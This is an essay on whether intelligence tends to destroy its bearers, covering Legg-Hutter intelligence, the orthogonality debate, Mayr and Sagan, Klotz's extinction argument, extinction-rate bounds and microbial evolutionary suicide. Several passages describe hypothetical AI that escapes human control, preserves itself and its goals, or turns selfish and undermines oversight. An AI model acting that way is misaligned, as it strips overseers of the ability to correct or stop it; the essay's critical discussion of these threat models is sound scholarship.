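# Whether Intelligence Can Be Self-Destructive, and Whether It Must Be Understood Before It Is Increased

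## What the question asks

Intelligence is self-destructive if using it tends to destroy the agent that has it, the agent's lineage, or the agent's makers. The idea comes up in evolutionary biology, philosophy and research on artificial intelligence (AI), where two questions about it are usually asked together. The first is whether being highly capable can lead an agent to cause such destruction. The second is whether people must understand how intelligence behaves and grows before they build more of it.

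The two questions can have different answers. Intelligence might be dangerous and still safe to increase without any theory, if its dangers appeared early, did little damage at first and could be fixed by trial and error. People learned to manage fire that way, long before anyone understood the chemistry of combustion. Or intelligence might be harmless and badly understood, as sleep is. Concluding that we must understand intelligence first because it is dangerous requires the further premise that the first serious mistake would leave nobody able to learn from it.

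Some AI research already separates the question of how intelligence grows from the question of whether that growth is harmful. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than people at such work could design better machines still. He called the result an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) studies that process and sets the risks aside. The paper uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI that does the work of producing more capable AI, whether the gains compound, progress speeds up only by some multiple, or the gains soon fizzle out. Which of these would happen is a matter of dynamics, meaning how capability and goals change over time when intelligence works on itself, on rivals and on its surroundings. Speed can add to the danger, since capability could outrun safety research and society's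 ability to respond, but a fast process need not be harmful.

### Ability and goals

There are dozens of definitions of intelligence. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) places the one from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) among the closest to a consensus: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." According to Legg and Hutter, reasoning, planning and learning produce this ability, but the definition does not list them, so it can cover a dog, a fly or a chatbot.

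Survival is not on the list either. In discussing tests for animals, Legg and Hutter remark that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth if intelligence were measured by survival or number of offspring. If the definition of intelligence included survival, self-destructive intelligence would be close to a contradiction in terms.

In Legg and Hutter's mathematical definition of intelligence, an agent acts, its environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the cycle repeats. The agent's success is the total reward it can expect over time. Someone has to decide how much distant rewards count, and a standard method multiplies the reward in cycle *i* by γ^*i*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.95, an agent that collects the full reward for a hundred cycles and then destroys itself forfeits only 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent, of the score it would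 have earned by lasting for ever, so its score is nearly perfect. Legg and Hutter reject any fixed horizon for a universal measure, because for every horizon some task needs a longer one. But people who test and reward agents in practice do have horizons, and an agent can be very able within the period they measure and ruinous just after it.

The definition leaves the goals open. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which can serve any end, including counting grains of sand or making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom allows some exceptions. Complex goals take up memory, so a very dim system may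 be unable to hold them, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Such a mind would be a simple case of intelligence ending itself entirely because of its goal.

The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers move from this possibility to much stronger claims about the AI that people will actually build, and so overstate the chance of hostile AI. The criticism is fair, since Bostrom's own argument doesn't give any probabilities.

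In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the usual case for AI as a threat to humanity uses "intelligence" in a different sense in each of its two premises. The first, that AI could escape human control, requires general intelligence, meaning the full range of human abilities or better. The second, that any intelligence can go with any goal, is about instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at finding the means to a goal. But a machine with general intelligence could also reason about ethics, and might conclude that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong.

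Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that an agent can reflect on a goal without giving it up. A paperclip maximiser that wonders whether to protect ecosystems instead would compare the two goals by the number of paperclips each would produce, and by that standard the old goal nearly always wins. He grants exceptions, such as when a stronger machine threatens to smash every paperclip unless the maximiser changes its goal. He also concedes that moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants, leaves part of the matter unsettled. The reply works for an agent with one fixed and explicit goal. It applies less well to human beings, who often do not know what their final goals are, which Häggström attributes to confusion rather than to greater intelligence.

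Another argument starts from the limits of computation. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces some 4 × 10^88 sequences, and the world is far less orderly than a chessboard. No agent can search every possibility, so every working intelligence needs a sense of what is relevant. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that this sense is already a set of values, and that a mind with one bizarre goal and no other values could not cope with the world. On his account, language models cope because they absorb human values from the same texts that give them human knowledge.

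This shows that ability needs some values, but not that those values must be kind. A chess program's rules for judging positions are also relevance filters, and they contain nothing about the opponent's welfare. Ability and goals can still vary independently over a wide range, though perhaps not all of it, and only tests can settle how firmly the values in human writing constrain a trained system.

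On a rival view, intelligence is not strictly a property of the agent itself. In a 1948 report discussed in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Alan Turing wrote that whether we regard a thing as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing. An observer who can predict its behaviour has little temptation to call it intelligent. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) attributes intelligence to agents together with their contexts and concludes that different intelligences do not share a single scale. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) treats calling a system intelligent as a judgement about how it handles particular situations.

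If these writers are right, "more intelligence" is incomplete until someone specifies the task and the environment. The ability view can accommodate most of this if its proponents name the environments in which they measure ability. It also has the practical advantage of letting us say that an ability stayed the same while the circumstances changed. Otherwise, we could not tell whether a disaster came from the ability or from the circumstances.

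### Who comes to harm, and how generally

Examples of self-destructive intelligence differ in who is endangered. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and died because this included his food. Heylighen uses the legend to illustrate goals that leave out something the agent also needs, so that the agent harms himself. Nuclear weapons endanger a species. The physics served the people who commissioned it, but a large enough war would reach everyone else as well. How long a species lasts (its persistence) is separate from how well its individual members do. The paperclip machine endangers its makers, because it could turn them into paperclips and continue to work perfectly.

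Whether intelligence is self-destructive depends on whose destruction is meant, because an agent and its makers can meet different fates. In *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, Menezes (2016) argues that any superintelligence designed by humans will discover how to rewrite its utility function, the measure of success that guides it, and will simplify that function until the superintelligence becomes inert. Its makers would be left with an idle machine. He argues that a superintelligence under evolutionary pressure would instead, in effect, pursue its own persistence and nobody could control it, which would put its makers in danger.

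There are two claims about how general the danger is. The structural claim is that any sufficiently general intelligence endangers itself, whatever its goals or circumstances. Klotz proposes a version of this claim but says the question is still open. The conditional claim is that intelligence endangers itself only when combined with certain goals, errors or competitive pressures.

A derivation could support the structural claim if it reached the danger from ability alone, with no premise about goals or rivals. Menezes attempts something similar, but even he exempts minds under selection from becoming inert. So could a record of many separate intelligent lineages and machines, with different goals and surroundings, all ruining themselves. The known record contains one technological species, which is still alive. A single capable civilisation that lasted a very long time without endangering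 itself would be strong evidence against the claim.

Testing the conditional claim means keeping ability fixed, changing the goal or the number of rivals, and seeing whether the danger appears or disappears. Researchers can do this with AI systems but not with civilisations.

"Endangers" also leaves unspecified how large the risk is and how it changes over time. Suppose, for illustration, that a civilisation runs a 10 per cent risk of destroying itself in each century. Its chance of lasting ten centuries is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, and given enough time its destruction is all but certain. If it instead learns and halves the risk every century, its chance of never destroying itself is about 81 per cent. A defender of the structural claim therefore has to show both that intelligence creates new risks and that it does not reduce them fast enough.

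### Three grades of understanding

"Understanding" is just as ambiguous. One kind is trend knowledge, which in AI means being able to forecast how capable a system will be without knowing why. Similarly, builders whose bridges of 50, 100 and 150 metres have stood can extrapolate to 200 metres without knowing why any of them holds.

Mechanistic understanding of an AI system means knowing which internal processes produce its behaviour, much as an engineer knows how a beam carries weight. If a beam grows equally in every dimension, its weight grows with the cube of its length, and the stress from that weight grows in proportion to the length. A large enough beam will therefore break under its own weight. The engineer can work out roughly what size that is, which builders can't do by extending a trend line from past successes.

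A bounding argument shows that some outcome cannot occur, and by what margin, even if much else is unknown. If the weakest part of a bridge can bear 300 tonnes of traffic and the deck has room for only 100, the weight of traffic cannot bring the bridge down, whichever lorries cross, and the margin is threefold. But the argument rules out only the causes of failure it accounts for. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State fell in 1940 in a moderate wind because its deck began to twist, a motion that a calculation of steady loads leaves out.

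Having one of these grades of understanding doesn't guarantee having another. A fuse limits the current in a circuit that nobody has traced, and a person may know a mechanism in great detail without being able to rule anything out. "Understand it before you increase it" can therefore be an easy demand, which forecasters may already meet, or a very hard one. A full mechanistic account of an AI system might be impossible, but a bound on one particular disaster might be enough.

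### Three families of argument and four questions

Arguments from evolution start from the fact that selection favours whatever spreads now, even if the lineage or its makers do not survive the result. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) extends this reasoning to competing AI agents, which could become selfish and undermine human control. Arguments from instrumental goals start from the claim that almost any final goal gives an agent reason to gather resources and to preserve itself and its goal. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) traces this claim to a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro. Arguments from cognitive limits start from bounded rationality, the idea that every real agent chooses with limited computation, knowledge and foresight. Some of its choices are therefore wrong, and they do more harm when the agent has more power.

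Judging a particular case requires answering four questions. The first is who is in danger, whether the agent, its lineage or its makers. The second is what causes the harm, which could be a badly chosen goal, a mistake, a rivalry or ability alone. The third is whether more intelligence would help. A more intelligent Midas might have foreseen that his food would turn to gold, but a more intelligent paperclip machine would only finish sooner. The fourth is what prior understanding would have changed, which depends on the level of understanding, who has it and which decision it comes in time to inform.

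## The evolutionary record of human intelligence

As far as anyone knows, only one species has ever built a technological civilisation, so arguments from evolution about whether intelligence lasts rest on a single case. In *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1995), Mayr, an evolutionary biologist, and Sagan, an astronomer, debated whether it was worth listening for radio signals from other civilisations, and disagreed about how much we can learn from the human case.

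### One success among billions

Mayr guessed that 30 million species are alive today and that a species lasts about 100,000 years on average. From this he estimated that billions of species have ever lived, perhaps as many as 50 billion. Only one founded a civilisation, whereas eyes evolved independently scores of times.

Mayr suggested two possible reasons why high intelligence is rare. Natural selection may not favour it, since millions of species get along without it. Or it may be extraordinarily hard to acquire. Brains use a great deal of energy, and Mayr found even modest intelligence only among birds and mammals. The human line split from that of chimpanzees about 5 million years ago, but the large brain appeared only in the last 6 per cent of that time. Mayr cited a proposal that our ancestors first had to stop living in trees, which freed mothers' arms to carry helpless infants while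 the infants' brains finished growing.

If species last 100,000 years, then 3.8 billion years of life allow 38,000 complete turnovers, and Mayr's figure of 50 billion species implies an average of about 1.3 million alive at any one time. Nobody knows whether that average is right. A larger problem is that the 50 billion species were not separate attempts at intelligence. The first technological species on any planet will count one success, itself, whether its arrival was a fluke or nearly inevitable.

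Sagan made a related objection. He said Mayr could not treat Earth as a fair sample for his figure of one in 50 billion and then reject it as evidence that technology can arise with 5 billion years of the planet's life remaining. Mayr answered that nobody has watched life evolve anywhere but on Earth, which is true but weakens both arguments equally.

Biologists still disagree about the two explanations. According to *The Cosmic Zoo*, intelligence evolved independently in several major groups of animals. Octopuses and their relatives can learn to make tools, as some vertebrates can, although their nervous systems are completely different. This suggests that moderate intelligence is fairly easy to evolve, though the step to a civilisation has happened only once. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* develops Mayr's other explanation. It proposes that the developmental obstacles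 are too small to account for the rarity of human-like intelligence, and that selection normally fails to retain it because its emotional and social complexity harms the animals that have it. If that is correct, intelligence is harmful long before anyone builds a weapon. This harm would explain why intelligent species rarely appear, but it would not show that an established one destroys itself.

Mayr also claimed that civilisations are always short-lived. He counted at least 20 in the last 10,000 years, only one of which developed radio. In his fable, distant astronomers send signals to Earth for a billion years and give up in 1900, just too early for anyone to reply. The argument depends on civilisations being able to listen only for a short period, not on people going extinct. None of his examples involved extinction. People went on living in Mesopotamia after Sumer fell, for instance.

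Sagan replied that a long-lived civilisation has to develop radio and radar, because sooner or later it must find and deflect an asteroid. He put the chance of a civilisation-destroying impact at about 1 in 2,000 per century. At that rate, the chance of at least one impact is about 5 per cent in 10,000 years and 63 per cent in 200,000. Mayr thought the argument unrealistic and asked how surviving an earlier impact could select for skill in electronics. It couldn't, but Sagan needed only a weaker kind of selection, in which civilisations without the technology eventually disappear.

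### The phrase "lethal mutation"

Many writers now credit Mayr with the view that human intelligence is a "lethal mutation". Resilience's *Are we too smart for our own good?* (2025) reports it as a conclusion he reached late in life. The phrase does not appear in Mayr's debate with Sagan, and it seems to come from the linguist Noam Chomsky.

In *Linguistic ruminations on lethal mutations*, Chomsky (1999) asked whether humans are "a kind of lethal mutation" and did not mention Mayr. In *Human intelligence and the environment*, Chomsky (2010) used the phrase to sum up what Mayr had "basically argued" against Sagan. In a later essay, *Prospects for Survival*, he introduced the phrase with "In other words", which again marks a paraphrase. He also attributed to Mayr a comparison with fast-mutating bacteria and with beetles that keep to a fixed niche, which is also missing from the debate. Slijepcevic,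 in *The Astrobiological Cat*, goes further and associates Mayr's side with the dangers of nuclear war and engineered plague, which Mayr did not discuss there.

If Mayr ever used the words "lethal mutation", he more likely did so in his 1994 essay *Does It Pay to Acquire High Intelligence?*, which he cites in the debate. But he cites it for the claim that high intelligence needs a rare combination of favourable circumstances to arise, which does not address how intelligence ends.

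The difference matters because Chomsky's own argument is weaker in one respect than the phrase suggests. He argues that a company director who counts the damage a business does to outsiders will lose the job to someone who ignores it, so people who reason well within their institutions can together wreck the climate. By his own account, regulation prevented financial crises for decades by making firms take such damage into account. His argument is therefore conditional on a certain kind of competition, and his remedy would not change anyone's intelligence.

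### Klotz's argument

Klotz comes much closer to saying that intelligence itself is the danger. He prefers to judge species by their persistence, because this measure applies to bacteria as well as primates and doesn't count intelligence as a success in itself. People tend to judge species by technology and control of the environment, which are the things people are good at.

Measured by how long they have lasted, the most successful organisms are simple. Cyanobacteria, which first filled the atmosphere with oxygen, have existed for about 3 billion years. Horseshoe crabs go back 450 million years, sharks more than 400 million and crocodilians about 250 million. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, so horseshoe crabs have lasted about 1,500 times as long.

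Klotz then treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, about 76 per cent of species died out, including every dinosaur except the birds. Small animals that ate many kinds of food and could shelter underground or in water did best. The surviving mammals had modest brains, which grew larger only afterwards, as they moved into the places the dinosaurs had left. The extinction 252 million years ago killed about 81 per cent of marine species, and again the survivors were small and unspecialised. Klotz concludes that intelligence helps a lineage exploit new opportunities after a catastrophe but doesn't help it survive one.

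He argues that general intelligence is the only biological strategy that creates threats to the existence of the species using it, which he calls the existential risk paradox. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. He thinks intelligence itself led to this, because the reasoning that lets a species understand and change its surroundings also lets it disrupt them in ways it can't predict.

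Klotz finally extends the argument to machines. Most work on AI risk focuses on misalignment, the possibility that a system's goals will conflict with human values. Klotz argues that if the danger comes from general intelligence itself, even a perfectly aligned AI would inherit it, and might reach the dangerous stage much faster than humans did.

### Crabs, species and lineages

The comparison with horseshoe crabs sets a whole lineage against a single species. Horseshoe crabs have existed for 450 million years as a group, through a long succession of species, none of which lasted that long. A fairer comparison would be with a group that includes humans, such as mammals, which have existed for more than 200 million years. If ancestors count, every living thing has an equally long record, as Sagan pointed out when he told Mayr that single-celled organisms are our ancestors too.

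Comparing species with species gives a quite different result. On Mayr's average of 100,000 years, humans have already lasted three times as long as a typical species. That average may well be too low. Harvard Magazine's *The Mammalian Life Span* gives half a million years for mammals and tens of millions for ants and trees, which would put *Homo sapiens* a little over halfway through the typical span of a mammal species. Neither figure makes the human record look like a failure. Klotz admits that 300,000 years is too short for a verdict and that he can compare humans only with lineages that have survived, but much of the force of the 1,500-fold contrast comes from comparing a single species with whole lineages.

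The mass extinctions are weak evidence for another reason. No species alive during them could have foreseen the disaster, so we can't learn from them whether foresight saves a species. Klotz finds it telling that palaeontologists' studies don't list brain size among the traits that helped animals survive the asteroid, but he also says those studies did not consider it. He grants that a more advanced intelligence might have fared differently, but calls this speculative.

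Some evidence in Klotz's paper points the other way. A wide geographic range was the trait that most consistently helped groups survive mass extinctions. Elsewhere he credits general intelligence with taking humans into deserts, tundra, tropical forests and remote islands. So intelligence gave our species the trait he identifies as the best protection, along with an unusually varied diet, although our large bodies are a disadvantage.

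The paradox is less exclusive to humans than Klotz makes it. Some bacteria poison their own surroundings until the whole population dies, with no intelligence involved. Humans do seem unique in the range of ways they could destroy themselves, and in knowing about them.

### Brain size and extinction

Studies of brain size can compare many species rather than humans alone, though brain size is an imperfect measure of intelligence. *Big-brained birds survive better in nature* (Sol, Székely and colleagues, 2007) compared adult death rates in more than 200 bird species and found lower rates in species with larger brains for their body size. The usual explanation is that a larger brain lets an animal adjust its behaviour when food runs short or conditions change.

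Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, examined 474 living mammal species. Species with larger brains tended to have longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters, and these traits were associated with a higher risk of extinction. Klotz presents the two studies together as a paradox in which the same trait helps the individual and harms the species.

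That reading leaves out half of the mammal result. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found no direct effect of brain size on extinction risk across the whole sample. Larger brains raised the risk indirectly, through slower breeding, and a direct link appeared only among primates. The study measured risk by a species' present conservation status, which depends largely on hunting and habitat loss, so a slow-breeding ape is at risk mainly because of people. The study is therefore better evidence that human intelligence endangers other species than that intelligence endangers the species that has it.

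The pattern reverses in the more distant past. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out in the period when mammoths and giant ground sloths disappeared. The living species had brains 53 per cent larger on average after the researchers allowed for body mass and taxonomic order, and 83 per cent larger in a model that used the full family tree. Even among large, slow-breeding animals, species with larger brains were more likely to survive.

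The results may be compatible. If the small-brained species that were easiest to wipe out are already extinct, a study of living mammals will not include them, and the disadvantage of slow breeding will stand out among the species that remain. Either way, a mammal whose brain is 50% larger than its relatives' still can't track asteroids or enrich uranium. These studies are evidence about whether moderately clever animals survive, but they provide very little evidence about technological species, which Klotz's argument depends on.

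### How large the natural risk can be

Humans have survived for about 300,000 years, which limits how high a constant yearly risk of extinction is likely to have been. A species with a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying out each year has about a 5 per cent chance of lasting that long (0.99999^300,000). At 1 in 10,000 a year, lasting that long would be almost impossible, and at 1 in a million it would be 74 per cent likely.

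If the chance of extinction is constant, Mayr's average species lifetime of 100,000 years also corresponds to a 1 in 100,000 chance each year. At that rate, only one species in twenty would last as long as humans have. With the average of half a million years usual for mammals, 55 per cent would. Whether humans have lasted unusually long therefore depends on which average is right.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this reasoning to bound the natural risk from all sources, including unknown ones. They assumed only that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. If it were 1 in 87,000, or about 1 in 870 per century, the chance would be 10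 per cent, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. Using the longer history of the genus *Homo* lowers this second limit roughly tenfold.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that survivorship bias does not undermine their bounds. The concern is that humans may merely have been lucky, since nobody could do the calculation if we had died out. The researchers also check their result against how long other mammal species and extinct human relatives lasted. Those species did not have to survive for us to exist, so the same luck can't explain their records.

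This bounding argument covers supervolcanoes, asteroids and natural disease, but only because those dangers have been present throughout, at roughly the same level.

The same method is nearly useless for newer dangers. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. Even if the weapons had carried a 1 in 35 chance of causing human extinction every year, humanity would still have had about a 10 per cent chance of surviving this long. Over a century, that annual rate adds up to a risk of almost 95 per cent. So the 10 per cent standard that limits natural risk to 1 in 870 per century cannot rule out a nuclear risk of almost 95 per cent. Nobody thinks the real risk is anywhere near that high, but the evidence for this comes from what people know about weapons and governments, and the length of the record adds very little.

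Estimates of human-made risk therefore rest on judgement. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 6. He attributed the largest share of that risk to AI and put the natural risk at about 1 in 10,000. The term "existential catastrophe" is broader than extinction, because it includes a permanent collapse that leaves some people alive. In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023, the median subject expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record on shorter-term questions, gave 1 per cent. There is no track record for judging which group is better at questions of this kind.

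Still, the lowest of these estimates is about ten times the upper bound on natural risk over the same period. If even the superforecasters are roughly right, then Klotz's central observation, that most of the danger to humanity now comes from humanity, is correct. It doesn't follow that every intelligent species must end up in the same position.

### The silence of the sky

Civilisations on other planets might seem to supply the missing cases. *The Great Filter*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), starts from the fact that nobody has seen any sign of a civilisation spreading through space. Many planets seem suitable for life, so at least one step between dead matter and a visible interstellar civilisation must be one that almost nothing gets past. This filter could be the origin of life or of complex cells, in which case humans have already passed it. It could also lie ahead, and Klotz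 suggests that technological intelligence might be the filter because it destroys those who have it.

The absence of visible alien civilisations doesn't show whether technological species rarely arise or rarely survive. Suppose, for illustration, that a galaxy has a billion suitable planets and produces about one visible civilisation. The chance that a given planet produces one is then about one in a billion. That would be true if one planet in a billion developed technology and every technological species survived, or if one planet in a thousand developed technology and one technological species in a million survived. We would see the same empty sky in either case, so the emptiness alone gives no reason to favour the explanation that technological species rarely survive.

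Choosing between them requires evidence about the individual steps. Longrich (2019), in *Evolution tells us we might be the only intelligent life*, argues that the hard steps are behind us. He notes that life, complex cells, photosynthesis and complex animals each arose only once on Earth, and reasons that events that happen only once are probably unlikely. This inference is not conclusive, because the first organisms to make such a step may have prevented others from making it. Sagan similarly suggested that the Aztecs didn't develop radio telescopes because Europeans conquered them, not because they lacked the ability.

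Mayr's and Klotz's arguments offer competing explanations for why we have found no evidence of extraterrestrial intelligence. If high intelligence appears in only one of 50 billion species, its rarity is enough to explain this without self-destruction. The stronger Mayr's case is, the less this lack of evidence supports Klotz's. Chomsky's phrase "lethal mutation" obscures this conflict because it combines the two arguments.

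The filter is an especially weak argument for danger from AI. A machine that killed its makers and went on pursuing large goals could spread through space, and it would be at least as visible as they would have been. If such disasters were common, the galaxy should not look empty. At most, the silence would fit intelligences that destroy themselves along with their makers, or machines that do not spread through space.

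### Dangers removed and dangers added

Klotz thinks the best objection to his view is that intelligence can prevent extinction, since no other species can decide to stop a catastrophe. He answers that no intelligent species has yet shown that it can prevent its own extinction, and that human history suggests intelligent species create such dangers faster than they learn to control them.

The first part of that answer has needed qualifying since 2022. In September of that year, NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately struck Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbit of just under 12 hours by about half an hour. Dimorphos was no threat to Earth, and the same spacecraft could not deflect an object like the one that killed the dinosaurs, which was about 10 kilometres across and had some 240,000 times the volume. But humans did deliberately change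 an asteroid's path, and if astronomers found a dangerous one decades ahead, its path would need to change only very slightly.

Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in *Dangers of asteroid deflection* (1994) that anyone able to steer an asteroid away from Earth could also steer one towards it. Since dangerous impacts are so rare, misuse might become the larger risk.

People have used their intelligence both to eradicate smallpox and to develop it as a weapon. The disease killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. Vaccination began without a mechanistic understanding of the disease, since Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, about a century before anyone discovered viruses. Doctors could learn by trial and error because a failed vaccination harmed only one patient. But smallpox had never come close to ending the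 species, and the Soviet Union went on developing the virus as a weapon after eradication, while routine vaccination stopped and immunity faded.

Counting successes and failures won't settle Klotz's claim, because they differ so much in size. Removing every natural threat would probably lower the risk of extinction by less than 1 in 870 per century. A species that did this but also created a new 1 in 100 risk of extinction would be worse off. Humans are roughly in that position on present estimates, and to that extent Klotz is right about the balance.

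He is less convincing when he treats the balance as a consequence of general intelligence alone. Nuclear arsenals exist because states with comparable abilities fear one another. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. If fewer warheads mean less danger, the danger fell as the rivalry eased, even though human ability did not decline, as the conditional claim predicts.

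The same distinction weakens his inference about aligned AI. He would have to show that a more capable system's power to change the world always grows faster than its power to foresee the results, and he can't show that from one species made up of competing states. A more modest version of the inference does hold up. An AI that faithfully serves its users would also serve users who are each other's enemies, and could help all of them build better weapons.

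## How competition can destroy a population, from bacteria to AI developers

Natural selection can drive a population extinct even without a changing climate or a new predator. A trait spreads because it benefits the individuals that carry it, but once nearly all of them carry it, the population can't survive. Biologists call this evolutionary suicide, and it can happen to organisms without brains. Klotz is therefore wrong about the mechanism when he claims that only general intelligence creates threats to its own species. He could fairly answer, though, that a colony of bacteria dying in one patch of soil is much less than the end of a species.

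### A mutant that always grows faster

Soil microbes feed on dead leaves by releasing enzymes that break the leaves' large molecules into ones small enough to absorb. These small molecules drift through the water, so neighbours that release no enzymes can feed on them too. In *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation*, Abs, Leman and Ferrière (2020) modelled what happens when the amount of enzyme microbes release can evolve.

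Each cell in the model spends a share φ of the carbon it absorbs on enzyme and the rest on growth. Suppose that all the resident cells have the same φ, that their numbers are steady, and that a mutant appears with a slightly different share, φ′. The mutant's growth rate per hour, *r*, is

*r* = (1 − φ′) × γ × *V* × *d*/(*K* + *d*) − *m*

Here *d* is the amount of dissolved carbon available as food, *V* is the maximum rate at which a cell can absorb it, and *K* is the amount of food at which a cell absorbs at half that rate. A fraction γ of the carbon that a cell puts into growth becomes new cell material, and the cell uses the rest for energy. The death rate is *m*.

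The mutant and the residents share the same water, so *d* is the same for both, and a single mutant is too rare to change it. The mutant differs only in the factor 1 − φ′. The selection gradient, which is the rate at which *r* changes as φ′ rises, is therefore −γ × *V* × *d*/(*K* + *d*). Every term after the minus sign is positive, so the gradient is always negative, and a mutant that makes less enzyme than the residents will outgrow them however little they make.

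In the model's default settings, *m* is 0.0002 per hour. If the residents spend half their carbon on enzyme and their numbers are steady, then 0.5 × γ × *V* × *d*/(*K* + *d*) must equal 0.0002, so γ × *V* × *d*/(*K* + *d*) must equal 0.0004. A mutant that spends 40 per cent grows at 0.6 × 0.0004 − 0.0002, or 0.00004 per hour. While it is rare, its descendants double about every two years. They eventually replace the residents, and then a mutant that spends 30 per cent has the same kind of advantage over those that spend 40 per cent.

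This can't go on forever, because enzyme wears out and the cells need food released by earlier enzyme to replace it. Below some value of φ, each batch of enzyme releases too little food to make the next, and selection pushes φ below that threshold. Abs and colleagues also simulated a single site that could support about ten cells. Populations generally lasted without mutation, but when mutation was included, most of the ten simulated populations died out, even though chance sometimes let a mutant that made more enzyme take over for a while.

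Soil is nevertheless full of microbes that make enzymes, so something must usually prevent this. When the researchers linked 100 sites in a grid and let cells spread only into empty or newly cleared ones, strains stayed apart and each lived mainly on the food its own enzyme released. Enzyme production could then survive if food did not drift too easily between sites. Slowing the drift a hundredfold raised the share at which evolution stabilized from about 0.02 to 0.2. But if migrating cells mixed with the residents of each site, cheats invaded and the whole grid was again certain to collapse. Survival therefore depends on having many separate populations, so that some can fail without causing the others to fail.

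### Why the collapse is sudden

Some populations need a minimum size to survive, because their members depend on one another. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. The bacterium *Corynebacterium ammoniagenes* makes its surroundings more alkaline, which helps it grow. *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions* reports that cultures of it survived only if they started with enough cells to change the medium by raising its pH.

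A population of this kind has two critical sizes, one at which it settles and a lower one below which it shrinks to nothing. Suppose these start at 180 and 20. As a harmful trait spreads, they might shift to 150 and 50, and later to 110 and 90. When they meet at 100, no size is sustainable any more, and the population dies out from more than half its original numbers. Counts alone would have shown a moderate decline and no sign that the next small step would lead to extinction. Hin and de Roos (2019), in *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*, define evolutionary suicide as adapting across an abrupt threshold of this sort.

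A trait can destroy a population without looking like cheating. Parvinen and Brännström (2016), in *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics*, modelled animals that search for a place to breed and can't breed alone. Suppose two animals sharing a site would have four offspring each, but three would have two each. The third arrival lowers the site's total from eight to six, but it may still do better to accept two offspring than to keep searching and perhaps have none. In some versions of the model, selection for settling in such sites lowers the birth rate until the population can't replace itself. In others, the population's size swings wildly from one generation to the next, and evolution changes the swings until one takes the population below the minimum it needs to survive. Both outcomes were exceptions, and evolution usually made the simulated populations more stable.

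### Bacteria that ruin themselves

The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* cooperates when it starves. Tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound, where a small minority turn into tough spores and many of the others die. Some strains make few spores on their own but more than their share when mixed with other strains.

In *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, Fiegna and Velicer (2003) mixed cheating strains with the normal strain and put the mixtures through several rounds of starvation, spore formation, germination and regrowth. Depending on the cheating strain, either the cheats persisted, only the cheats died out, or the whole mixture died out.

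*Mutation of rpoB Shifts the Nutrient Threshold Triggering Myxococcus Multicellular Development* reports a later experiment in which one such cheat rose from 1 per cent of the starting cells to about 25 per cent of the surviving spores in a single round. If it kept the same advantage for another round, it would make up more than 90 per cent, leaving very few cells to exploit. In both experiments the researchers added the cheats themselves, so the results show that a cheat can spread and bring a population down, but not how often one arises in the wild.

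Bacterial strains that are all good at making spores can also destroy each other when mixed. In *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium* (2005), Fiegna and Velicer paired nine natural strains from widely separated places. In most pairs, at least one strain strongly harmed the other. The harm was often mutual and reduced the total number of spores, and in some cases the whole mixture died.

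*Ecological suicide in microbes* (Ratzke, Denk and Gore, 2018) describes populations that died out more quickly. The researchers grew a soil bacterium of the genus *Paenibacillus* in a medium with 1 per cent glucose. The cells turned the sugar into acids, which lowered the pH from neutral to about 4, too acidic for the bacterium to survive. After 24 hours the researchers found no living cells.

To check that the acid was responsible, they added phosphate, a buffer that resists changes in pH. The population died at 10 millimolar, died more slowly at 14, and survived at 100. At 26 millimolar, cultures that started dense killed themselves, while those that started sparse survived. Anything that slowed growth could therefore rescue the population. It survived when given less sugar, or moderate doses of an antibiotic, alcohol or salt, all of which kill bacteria at higher doses.

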